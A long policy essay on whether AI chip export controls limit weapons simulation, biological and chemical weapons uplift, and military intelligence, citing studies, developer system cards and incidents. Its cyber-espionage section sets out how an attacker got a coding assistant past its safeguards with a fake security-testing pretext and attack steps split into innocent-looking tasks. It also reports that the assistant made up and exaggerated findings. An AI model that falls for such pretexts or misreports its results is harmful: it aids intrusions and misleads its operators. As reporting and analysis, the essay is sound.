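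Chip designers have followed demand from AI toward lower-precision arithmetic. Nvidia rates its H100 at about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second and about 990 trillion 16-bit operations, nearly fifteen times as many. Its later Blackwell Ultra chips, designed for AI, have only a small fraction of the H100's 64-bit speed. A weapons laboratory would do better to run simulations on other processors.

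AI chips can still be used for simulation. Two H100s together are rated for more 64-bit operations per second than the 92 trillion reached by the world's fastest computer in January 2005, an IBM machine. Programmers can also split one high-precision multiplication into several low-precision ones, which recovers part of the lost capacity. A control on AI chips therefore limits simulation as well as training, even if a regulator mentions only training.

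Regulators' measures of computing power reflect the difference in precision. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, approved a replacement for MTOPS that counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, which excludes all the 16-bit arithmetic in an AI chip. BIS's current measure, total processing performance, includes it.

### Where AI models can help weapons designers

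The clearest overlap is the surrogate model, a neural network trained to predict the results of a simulation. A laboratory runs its physics program many times with different inputs and trains the network on the results. The trained network can give an approximate answer in a fraction of a second, where the original program might take hours. Designers can then compare many more options and save the full simulation for the most promising.

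Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, used this approach for fusion experiments at its National Ignition Facility. The researchers trained a network on many simulations and adjusted it with results from earlier experiments. They estimated a more than 70% chance of success before the December 2022 experiment, the facility's first in which the fuel released more energy than the lasers had delivered.

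The laboratory in that example could build a useful surrogate because it already had a good physics program and real experiments to correct it against. A network trained on a poor simulation will run faster but reproduce the simulation's mistakes. Surrogates therefore mainly help the states that already gain most from simulation and do little for a country with no test data.

Scientists use a similar method to study materials. They train a network on quantum-mechanical calculations of how atoms attract and repel each other, and use it to simulate far larger groups of atoms than those calculations could handle. Chemists use these simulations to look for better batteries, and a weapons laboratory could use them to learn how metals or plastics in a warhead change over decades.

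Surrogates and materials models are usually small compared with the large language models that dominate the debate on AI chips. Most of the computing often goes into the simulations that produce their training data. Training such a model for a weapons programme could fall within BIS's May 2025 statement, but restrictions on large clusters would do little to stop it.

Large language models could help weapons researchers write and check code, search old reports or plan calculations. The American weapons laboratories have begun to use them. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers there and at Livermore and Sandia. In July 2025 Livermore extended access to Anthropic's Claude to about 10,000 staff.

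These agreements show that people who know weapons work well expect the models to be useful. They are weaker evidence about proliferation, because a model can save a laboratory's staff a lot of time on software and paperwork without improving its warheads, and much of the work at these laboratories has nothing to do with warheads. A laboratory also does not have to train such a model itself. Livermore took a finished one from a company, and a Chinese laboratory could do the same with a Chinese company's model. Restricting training capacity would matter to that laboratory only if it left Chinese companies with noticeably worse models and the difference affected weapons work.

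### What the documented cases involved

American authorities and journalists have described several cases in which Chinese weapons programmes obtained or used computing technology. These cases are good evidence of demand for computing power, but the documented use is simulation rather than AI training.

In April 2021 BIS put seven Chinese supercomputing organisations on the Entity List, including four national supercomputing centres and the chip designer Tianjin Phytium. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021) linked them to supercomputers used by China's military, its military modernisation "and/or" its WMD programmes. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called supercomputing vital for nuclear, hypersonic and other weapons. BIS set a presumption of denial for licence applications, according to the Federal Register's *Addition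 of Entities to the Entity List* (2021).

The department's announcement mentions hypersonic weapons only in Raimondo's general statement and describes no particular missile calculation, although people often remember these listings as a response to hypersonic missile simulation. It also does not mention AI training.

The case closest to actual warheads involves the China Academy of Engineering Physics, China's main nuclear weapons laboratory, which the United States blacklisted in 1997. In January 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that the laboratory had bought American chips from resellers in China at least a dozen times since 2020. The Journal also found at least 34 of the laboratory's research papers from the previous decade that mentioned American chips, and nuclear experts judged that at least seven of these papers concerned maintaining the stockpile. Data Center Dynamics summarises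 the findings in *China's nuclear weapons lab has bought US chips for years despite bans*.

Many of the chips went to a group that studies fluid dynamics, a field that includes modelling nuclear explosions, according to the news outlet SAN. The chips were ordinary commercial products. TechSpot's *Chinese nuclear weapons institute uses Intel, Nvidia hardware despite US tech ban* names Intel's Xeon Gold server processors and Nvidia's GeForce RTX graphics cards, which gamers buy. The graphics cards are slow at 64-bit arithmetic and would suit machine learning better than precise simulation, so the laboratory may have trained small models on them, though this is only a guess from the hardware. These accounts describe simulation work, and a dozen purchases of such parts would not indicate that anyone was training a large model.

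The best-documented case concerns Cadence Design Systems, a Californian maker of chip-design software and hardware. Cadence was the exporter in the July 2025 settlement of about $140 million in criminal and civil penalties. Its customer was the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which is under China's Central Military Commission. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 for using American parts to build supercomputers that were, in the words of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, "believed to support nuclear explosive simulation".

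On the day of the listing, Cadence's export control officer emailed colleagues that sales to NUDT would now need a licence. Staff at the Chinese subsidiary kept selling to the university under an alias, Central South CAD Center, and installed equipment on its campus. The subsidiary's head of sales told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive". The Department of Justice counted at least 59 exports up to September 2020.

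The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) valued the goods at $45.3 million in its own settlement, *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025). Cadence admitted 56 violations over these sales and two more over transfers to Phytium, the chip designer that BIS listed in 2021. It also agreed to plead guilty to a criminal conspiracy charge, subject to a judge's approval.

Cadence supplied the university with tools for designing chips, not with AI chips or any other finished chips, and neither agency mentioned AI training when announcing the penalties. The case shows that a Chinese military university wanted its own processors badly enough to buy the design tools under another name. The sales were illegal because of a weapons use, the simulation of nuclear explosions.

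## Do AI models help anyone make biological or chemical weapons?

The documented nuclear cases involve simulation, so they don't show how much a trained model would add. The evidence on biological and chemical weapons is more direct. Researchers have measured how much better people given an AI model do at related tasks than people without one. Specialists call this difference uplift.

The biosecurity researcher David Manheim says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that "AI bio is not one thing", and it helps to separate two kinds of model. A general language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, gives advice. It can summarise the literature, plan an experiment or suggest why one failed. Developers train a design model on data about molecules, proteins or genomes, rather than on ordinary text, so that it can propose new ones.

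Nearly all of the experiments test whether an existing language model helps novices, whereas the export controls target states that could train their own models and already have experts. The results for novices may not hold for a government laboratory with decades of practice, which has different problems from a beginner who cannot keep cells alive.

### What language models add for novices

In two early studies from January 2024, language models made little measurable difference. RAND, an American think tank, had teams role-play planning a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Graders found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students about the steps in creating a biological threat. With GPT-4, the biologists' accuracy rose by an average of 0.88 points out of 10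 and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant. Models have improved so much since then that both studies are now mainly of historical interest.

By 2025 language models were outscoring specialists on written tests. That year SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, published the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment and how to fix it. Three dozen leading virologists averaged 22% on the parts they took, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, while the latest models score 55% to 61% without human help. The article gives the number of questions as 322, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 279 in the full set, of which 172 need images. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge, so a high score does not mean that a model could guide someone through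 making a weapon from start to finish.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested what novices can do with such models. Their 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Participants with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

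The assisted novices also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have favoured the novices, and only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were probably not using them as effectively as they could have.

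Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the question in a real laboratory and got a much less dramatic result. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked alone, and nobody taught them any laboratory technique beyond safety rules. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

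The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. The researchers had expected far more of them to succeed, as had the specialists and practised forecasters they surveyed:

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Three core tasks, assumed in planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Three core tasks, forecast in the survey | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Three core tasks, actual | 5.2% | 6.6% |
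| Growing cells (one of the three), actual | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only four people with language models and five without them completed the core tasks. The difference in growing cells fell just short of statistical significance, although the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. That group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The main result is only weak evidence that the models made no difference, because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined results from all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that language models multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could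 reduce the chance by about a quarter or more than double it. The models of mid-2025 are unlikely to have a very large effect on novices, but a moderate one is quite possible.

### Why test scores and laboratory results differ

Much laboratory skill, such as telling healthy cells from sick ones by eye, is tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and doing and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, probably because video shows movements more clearly than text can describe them.

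Novices are also poor judges of a model's answers. Experts write the questions in tests such as SecureBio's, using precise technical terms, but a beginner may not know what to ask or notice that a reply is wrong. In the trial, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times. Participants who used the models more heavily were no more successful at growing cells. Between the second and the eighth week, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more confident that models would have helped.

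Building a weapon also takes many steps, all of which must succeed. Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that someone with a 50% chance at each of seven steps has less than a 1% chance of completing all seven. Help with one or two steps still leaves the overall chance low.

But small gains at every step would compound. If a model multiplied the chance of success at each of the seven steps by 1.42, the central estimate from the laboratory trial, each chance would rise from 50% to 71% and the chance of completing them all from 0.8% to about 9%. This is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that the same factor applies to every step. The trial did not cover obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory or delivering a weapon, for example.

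Models have also improved since the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues note that newer AI systems built for biology make far fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, one of the tasks the models in the trial did badly. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst the most advanced models could do.

### The thresholds that developers set

AI developers have had to decide how to treat their models without waiting for better trials. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI described this as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help.

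Anthropic had taken a similar step two months earlier with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) explains that the company applied stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help with weapons development. Part of the evidence came from a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as the group without a model. However, the trial tested planning, which is the part of the work where models help most. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers, lists no such trial for the other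 six, although OpenAI had run its study of biologists and students the year before.

In 2026 Anthropic has judged its models against two thresholds. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic treated Claude Mythos Preview as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities in its system card of April 2026, and reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5 in June, Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.1 in September. Treating the models as having CB-1 capabilities is partly a precaution, since Anthropic wrote in June that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes that threshold.

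Anthropic changed the definition of CB-2 between April and June. In April, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing make weapons far more damaging than the COVID-19 pandemic. Anthropic conceded that many models already met this definition if it was read very literally, because they make such teams more productive in general, and said it would probably revise the wording. Under the June definition, a model crosses the threshold only if it can replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

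A model that makes an expert team faster can therefore stay below CB-2. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as such a model, saying it can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams at developing novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". A state weapons programme is a well-resourced expert team, so for export controls this assessment matters more than the finding that the model is below the threshold.

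Anthropic judges its own products, and outsiders can check little of the evidence. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But it objected that the decision may rest on the opinions of fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemical weapons, and that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent assessment of chemical and biological risks.

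### Models that design molecules, proteins and genomes

Concern about design models became widespread in 2022, when Urbina and three colleagues described an experiment with a small drug-discovery company's software. The software normally avoids toxic molecules, but they had it search for them. In less than six hours it generated about 40,000 candidates, including known nerve agents and new molecules that it predicted to be more toxic. The researchers made none of them. A chemist can't learn from a predicted toxicity how to produce a molecule in quantity or whether it will remain stable in storage, and states that want chemical weapons already have highly toxic compounds to choose from.

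In biology, researchers have gone further and made what a model designed. A team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used models called Evo to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. The team posted a preprint in September 2025, and Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* dates the two institutions' announcement to August 2026. The team tested roughly 300 designs, and 16 produced viruses that infected and killed bacteria. Evo's developers had deliberately excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data.

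A model can now design a whole working virus, though a very small one. But about 95% of the designs failed, and the team could find the working ones only by making and testing them. Such a model is much more useful to a laboratory that can test hundreds of candidates than to an amateur who would struggle to make one.

Design models could also weaken an existing safeguard. Many companies that make DNA to order check each order against lists of dangerous sequences. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI software could redesign proteins of concern so that they no longer resembled the listed sequences. The team generated more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins on a computer, and some screening programs missed many of them. After developers updated the programs, they caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The team did not make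 the proteins, so it relied on predictions of which variants would still be harmful.

General language models are also starting to do design work. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was the first model in its tests to nearly match leading experts at predicting what a biological sequence does and designing better ones. According to Enikos, a Greek news site, The New York Times found that experts worry more about the month-to-month progress of models trained directly on biological data than about today's chatbots. One of those experts, Drew Endy of Stanford, thinks models like Claude have a relatively limited effect on present biological risk. Like AlphaFold 2, design models can take far less computing power to train than large language models.

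### What is known about experts and states

Studies of experts are rarer and much smaller than studies of novices. For the June 2026 assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic had ten PhD chemists, none of them weapons specialists, work separately on a novel chemical threat. Seven used the model and three had only the internet. The chemists with the model did significantly better, and they generally rated its help as moderate. It made arithmetic mistakes, produced few original ideas and gave invented figures as confidently as real ones. It was more useful to people who knew more, which suggests that an experienced weapons laboratory could gain more from it than these chemists did.

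In another exercise, six biologists were each paired with a specialist in language models to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist produced better plans than all three teams that had one. The teams took 16 hours, and expert graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But every team used the model, so the time saved is only an estimate, and the teams produced plans rather than a tested defence.

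Anthropic reported similar results in April. Biology PhDs who used Mythos Preview to construct a catastrophic scenario all produced plans with critical flaws, while specialists working with the model consistently produced largely feasible ones. These were again plans on paper. Individual experts have described similar experiences. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for its developer, said it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the chatbots' answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm.

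A model can also add less for people who are already experts. In the seven-step example, a team that succeeds nine times in ten at each step already has a 48% chance of completing them all, so even perfect advice could only about double it. The Soviet Union employed thousands of researchers in its biological weapons programme decades before there were useful AI models. A state with such experience would probably benefit from faster work and from help with weapons that nobody has made before. A state with little experience falls between such a state and the novices in the trials, and no published experiment has measured how much a model would help it.

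A little evidence also comes from actual use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. At least four involved state-linked research, including work planned for a military institute. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It withheld the names of the countries, although Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* mentions Iran in its headline.

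Claude's help in these cases varied. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with older, weaker models, and Anthropic judged that they had provided mainly clerical help with data and study plans. In another case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It did not conclude from the cases that a biological threat was imminent. Anthropic has publicly supported export controls on chips, so it is not a neutral observer of export policy.

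Still, the scientists got round Anthropic's regional restrictions to use an American model, which suggests that it was better for their purposes than the models they could use openly. This supports the argument that holding back a state's models would slow some of its research. But they got this help without training a model or importing any chips, and when Claude refused requests, one service sent them to another company's model. A state could also steal a model. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards.

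Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes, wants to deny researchers from Russia, China and North Korea access to such models. He told The New York Times that all three countries "continue to develop prohibited biological weapons" (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, 2026). His claim is stronger than that of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which judged in its 2024 public assessment only that they probably have the capability. If Weber is right, even modest help to their laboratories could matter more than a large improvement in a novice's test score.

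One of Anthropic's five cases comes close to the risk BIS warned about in May 2025, that training AI models could support weapons work. A researcher in a state-supported programme used Claude to build a system that generates and improves variants of natural toxins. The stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the system could also propose harmful compounds. Anthropic's safety filter let most of the work through because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons, and the researcher was an expert designing new molecules.

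## What would military intelligence gain from large AI models?

Intelligence work consists largely of listening, reading, looking at pictures and writing reports. General AI models can already do a good deal of this, and using the results requires no fissile material or laboratory skill. An intelligence service can use a general model unchanged, fine-tune one (train it further on the service's own material), or train a new one from scratch. Training a large language model from scratch takes by far the most computing power of the three.

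The best public evidence comes from American and Israeli intelligence services. Some of it concerns civilian agencies such as the CIA, whose analysts do much the same work as military analysts.

### Translating intercepts

Armies intercept far more conversations than their linguists can listen to. Unit 8200 of Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate uses small language models to transcribe calls, translate them from spoken Arabic into Hebrew and search them for keywords, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian. Commanders in the West Bank can read the translations without knowing Arabic or going through the unit's language centres. Intelligence sources told the reporters that these models, together with mass surveillance, had led to many more arrests.

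The unit also began training a large model. It had asked OpenAI for direct access to the model behind ChatGPT so that it could run the model on its own offline network, but OpenAI refused. The officer leading the project said that existing models also handled only standard Arabic, not the dialects people speak on the phone. Transcripts of everyday conversations are scarce on the internet, but Unit 8200 had intercepted millions of them. One source put the training material at 100 billion words. If all of it were speech, it would last about 11 million hours, and one linguist working full time would need more than 5,000 years to hear it.

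This is the clearest public case of a military intelligence service training its own large language model. The reporters did not establish whether Unit 8200 trained the model from scratch or built on an existing one, and when they published in March 2025 it was unclear whether the army had started using it. The unit also depended on reservists who worked on language models at technology companies, and most countries could not call up people with that experience.

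A general model is probably good enough to translate widely written languages. Translation was among the uses the CIA tested in about 300 AI projects in 2025, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

### Reading satellite images

Image analysts mostly use specially trained models. At the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite images for American forces and policymakers, computer vision models detect objects so that analysts know where to look first. The agency's previous director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described its method to The Cipher Brief as "We train models". His successor told Congress in *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp* (2026) that the agency expects the data it takes in to more than triple by 2032.

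Developers usually train such a model on pictures in which people have marked the ships, aircraft or vehicles. It can be much smaller than a large language model because its task is much narrower. According to Breaking Defense, Whitworth said in June 2025 that the agency was already sending out some products without "human hands", labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). A language model would make searching more convenient by letting an analyst ask in ordinary words, but the vision model would still have to find the ship.

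### Fusing sources and choosing targets

Fusion means combining reports about the same thing from different sources, such as a photograph of a truck, a radio signal from the same road and an informant's description of the driver. The US military does this with the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, this was ten times what was possible before the system existed. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons.

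Maven includes Claude, Anthropic's general language model. Anthropic won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, and the military also used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). The Decoder credits Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran, but the Pentagon has not explained exactly how it used the model. The figure of 1,000 strikes reflects the work of the whole platform, including its vision models, databases and human planners, so it does not measure what a large language model added.

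On the first day of the war, a US missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. Officers had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to preliminary findings reported by The New York Times (2026). The building had once been part of the military base next door. An analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool not linked to the official target database, The Decoder reports, citing the LA Times. Sources told CNN that officials had also ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

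Former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts rather than AI for the strike on a school in Iran, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. That seems fair on the public evidence, but the strike still shows a limit of data fusion. A model can combine only the records that people have connected to it, and planners who receive ten times as many targets have less time to check each one. Defense One (2026) warned that the Pentagon's push for faster AI deployment could overwhelm its planners' ability to validate data.

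Even a modest error rate produces many mistakes when a program assesses people on a large scale. According to +972 Magazine, the Israeli army used a program called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants, although the army knew that the program was wrong about 10% of the time. At that rate, a list of 30,000 people would contain about 3,000 mistakes.

### Drafting assessments

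The CIA first used AI to generate an intelligence report in 2025, according to a speech by its deputy director, Michael Ellis, covered in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The agency plans to give analysts AI "coworkers" that draft key judgements, edit for clarity and check drafts against its professional standards. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. These tasks suit a general model with access to the agency's files, and Ellis spoke of buying from several suppliers rather than training a model at the agency.

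Errors are harder to catch at this stage. An analyst can check a doubtful translation against the recording, but may have to wait months to learn that a forecast was wrong. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. A service could therefore write more reports faster without understanding its opponent any better.

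### Running cyber operations with a rented model

Intelligence services also break into computer networks to steal information. In June 2025 OpenAI reported on Chinese operations that used its commercial tools to collect information and influence opinion, according to *New Report Shows How China Uses AI to Augment its Online Intelligence* (2025), from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies. In September Anthropic found a group using Claude to carry out break-ins. Anthropic judged the group, which it named GTG-1002, to be sponsored by the Chinese state, and described the campaign that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

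The group went after roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the following way:

1. A human operator chose a target and told Claude that it was helping a cybersecurity firm test the target's defences.
2. The group's own software split the attack into small technical jobs, each of which looked legitimate by itself.
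3. Claude mapped the target's network, found a weakness, wrote code to exploit it and reported back.
4. The operator reviewed the findings and decided whether to go ahead.
5. Claude collected passwords, tried them on other systems, copied databases and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The software around Claude relied mostly on freely available security tools. A model could also save analysts time after a break-in by sorting the stolen data.

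Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it found them. All of this comes from Anthropic's own report, and outsiders cannot examine the usage records behind its estimate of Claude's share of the work.

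GTG-1002 did not train a model or need advanced chips of its own, so restrictions on training capacity would not have stopped this campaign. Anthropic also did not name the Chinese agency behind the group. If it was a civilian spy agency, the military-intelligence rule would not cover it.

### What China's armed forces are asking for

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, does not hold public briefings on its intelligence software, so researchers rely on patents, academic articles and procurement notices. The most detailed study of the PLA's use of AI for intelligence is Haver (2025), *Artificial Eyes*, written for the security company Recorded Future. Haver concluded that the PLA has "likely" bought generative AI for intelligence work and that it seems to prefer models fine-tuned for the purpose, because it recognises the limitations of general ones.

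The patent applications she found start from models that somebody else trained:

| Filed | Applicant | Purpose | Models named |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | War Research Institute, Academy of Military Science | Turn online reports of political and economic events into datasets | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| September 2024 | Systems Engineering Institute, same academy | Summarise public material | Many, including ChatGPT, Llama, Claude, ChatGLM and ERNIE |
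| October 2024 | National University of Defense Technology | Process satellite images on request | Llama 2 and Code Llama, 7 billion weights each |
| October 2024 | Research institute of the arms maker Norinco | Support every stage of intelligence work | ChatGLM |
| December 2024 | Information research centre, Academy of Military Science | Write Chinese briefs from English websites | Llama, BLOOM, ChatGLM, Qwen and Baichuan |

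Norinco's plan is the most ambitious. Engineers would build nine datasets from agents' reports, intercepted signals, imagery, captured or observed equipment and public sources, and military specialists would check the examples used for fine-tuning. The engineers would also keep a separate store of current intelligence for the model to search when it answers, because training gives a model no information about later events. The PLA's newspaper pointed out this limitation in August 2024.

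The best-known Chinese example before 2025 was ChatBIT. Researchers from the Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities built it by fine-tuning a 13-billion-weight Llama model, published by Meta, for open-source intelligence, which is intelligence drawn from public material. They claimed it could support analysis and command decisions, but warned that language models at the time made up too much information to be used directly in this work. ChatBIT is now dated, since much stronger Chinese open-weight models became available soon afterwards.

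DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 a month later. By late May 2025, Haver had counted over 150 references to DeepSeek in military and defence-industry procurement documents, some of them duplicates. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek models and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). In December 2025, the Pentagon told Congress that China had been catching up with the United States in generative AI (DefenseScoop, *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs*, 2025).

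Some of these requests are clearly for intelligence work. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek system for translation, extraction of key information, flight path analysis and image comparison, as McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Another unit wanted a cyber training range that could connect to DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack". A third asked for sixteen of Nvidia's export-controlled H100 chips to use with DeepSeek and Qwen models in electromagnetic and infrared research. Sixteen chips are enough to run or fine-tune such models, but at the speed assumed in the earlier example they would need about 30 years to train a 70-billion-weight model from scratch.

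### How far tenders and patents can be trusted

A patent application describes an idea that the applicant may never have built. A tender shows what a unit wanted and an award notice shows that it chose a supplier, but neither shows that the system works. Haver did not test the technical claims and warned that sellers have reason to exaggerate. One seller, TRS, lists military universities among the customers for its intelligence model, but its whole open-source intelligence business brought in only about $3.4 million in 2024. Another Chinese firm claimed to have tracked more than 100 US warships in early 2026 by comparing public ship and flight data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that American officials doubted such firms could penetrate US stealth communications.

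Among hundreds of likely references to generative AI in procurement records, Haver identified only three likely purchases or attempted purchases for intelligence. One buyer wanted a model to analyse news and social media, and another wanted tools for scientific and technical intelligence. The third wanted early warning of infectious diseases, which most people would not call military intelligence. Another fifteen projects may also have been for intelligence, but the documents contained too little detail to tell.

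In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of documents in six months that called for DeepSeek-based tools, on a platform that carries about 25,000 notices a day. Reuters, which saw their findings early, could not authenticate every tender, according to IBTimes UK. But the PLA probably does not advertise its most sensitive intelligence projects, so the public record could miss the most important ones.

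Chinese military authors disagree about how useful the models are. Cheung and Lau quote claims that DeepSeek could combine radar, satellite and drone data in real time. They also quote complaints that its tactical advice is unstable, with over-aggressive target assignments, and that tests used samples too small to trust. Some of this literature gets basic facts wrong. Experts at a PLA artillery academy described V3 as more compact than R1, although DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further and the two have the same number of weights.

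CSET's larger studies give better evidence of broad demand. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of PLA requests from 2023 and 2024 related to command, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from the same two years, which cover all kinds of military AI and not only intelligence. Traditional defence suppliers led, but companies from outside the defence industry won 764 contracts, according to Army Recognition. This supports BIS's claim that sellers cannot easily tell civil from military users in China.

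### Would an intelligence service need to train its own model?

The evidence is considerably stronger for intelligence uses than for weapons of mass destruction. American and Israeli forces have used language models in real operations, and a state-linked group has used one to steal data. But Israel's Unit 8200 is the only service in these cases that may have trained a large model from scratch. The others bought or rented access to a commercial model, or adapted one whose weights anyone could download. Supporters of export controls can answer that a state still needs its own training capacity to have the best models, keep secrets and avoid depending on foreigners.

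Having the best model matters less for routine work, because an intelligence service can probably translate and summarise adequately with a year-old one. It matters more for cyber operations, where a stronger model may find weaknesses that an older one misses. According to Defense One, in April 2026 Anthropic was withholding from the public one such model, which the company said had already found thousands of vulnerabilities. A foreign service cannot simply rent a model that is not on sale. McFaul and Bresnick, who favour chip controls, say that commercial laboratories, not the government, develop China's most capable models, many of them on American-designed chips. The PLA then uses these models, so in their view slowing the laboratories would also slow the PLA.

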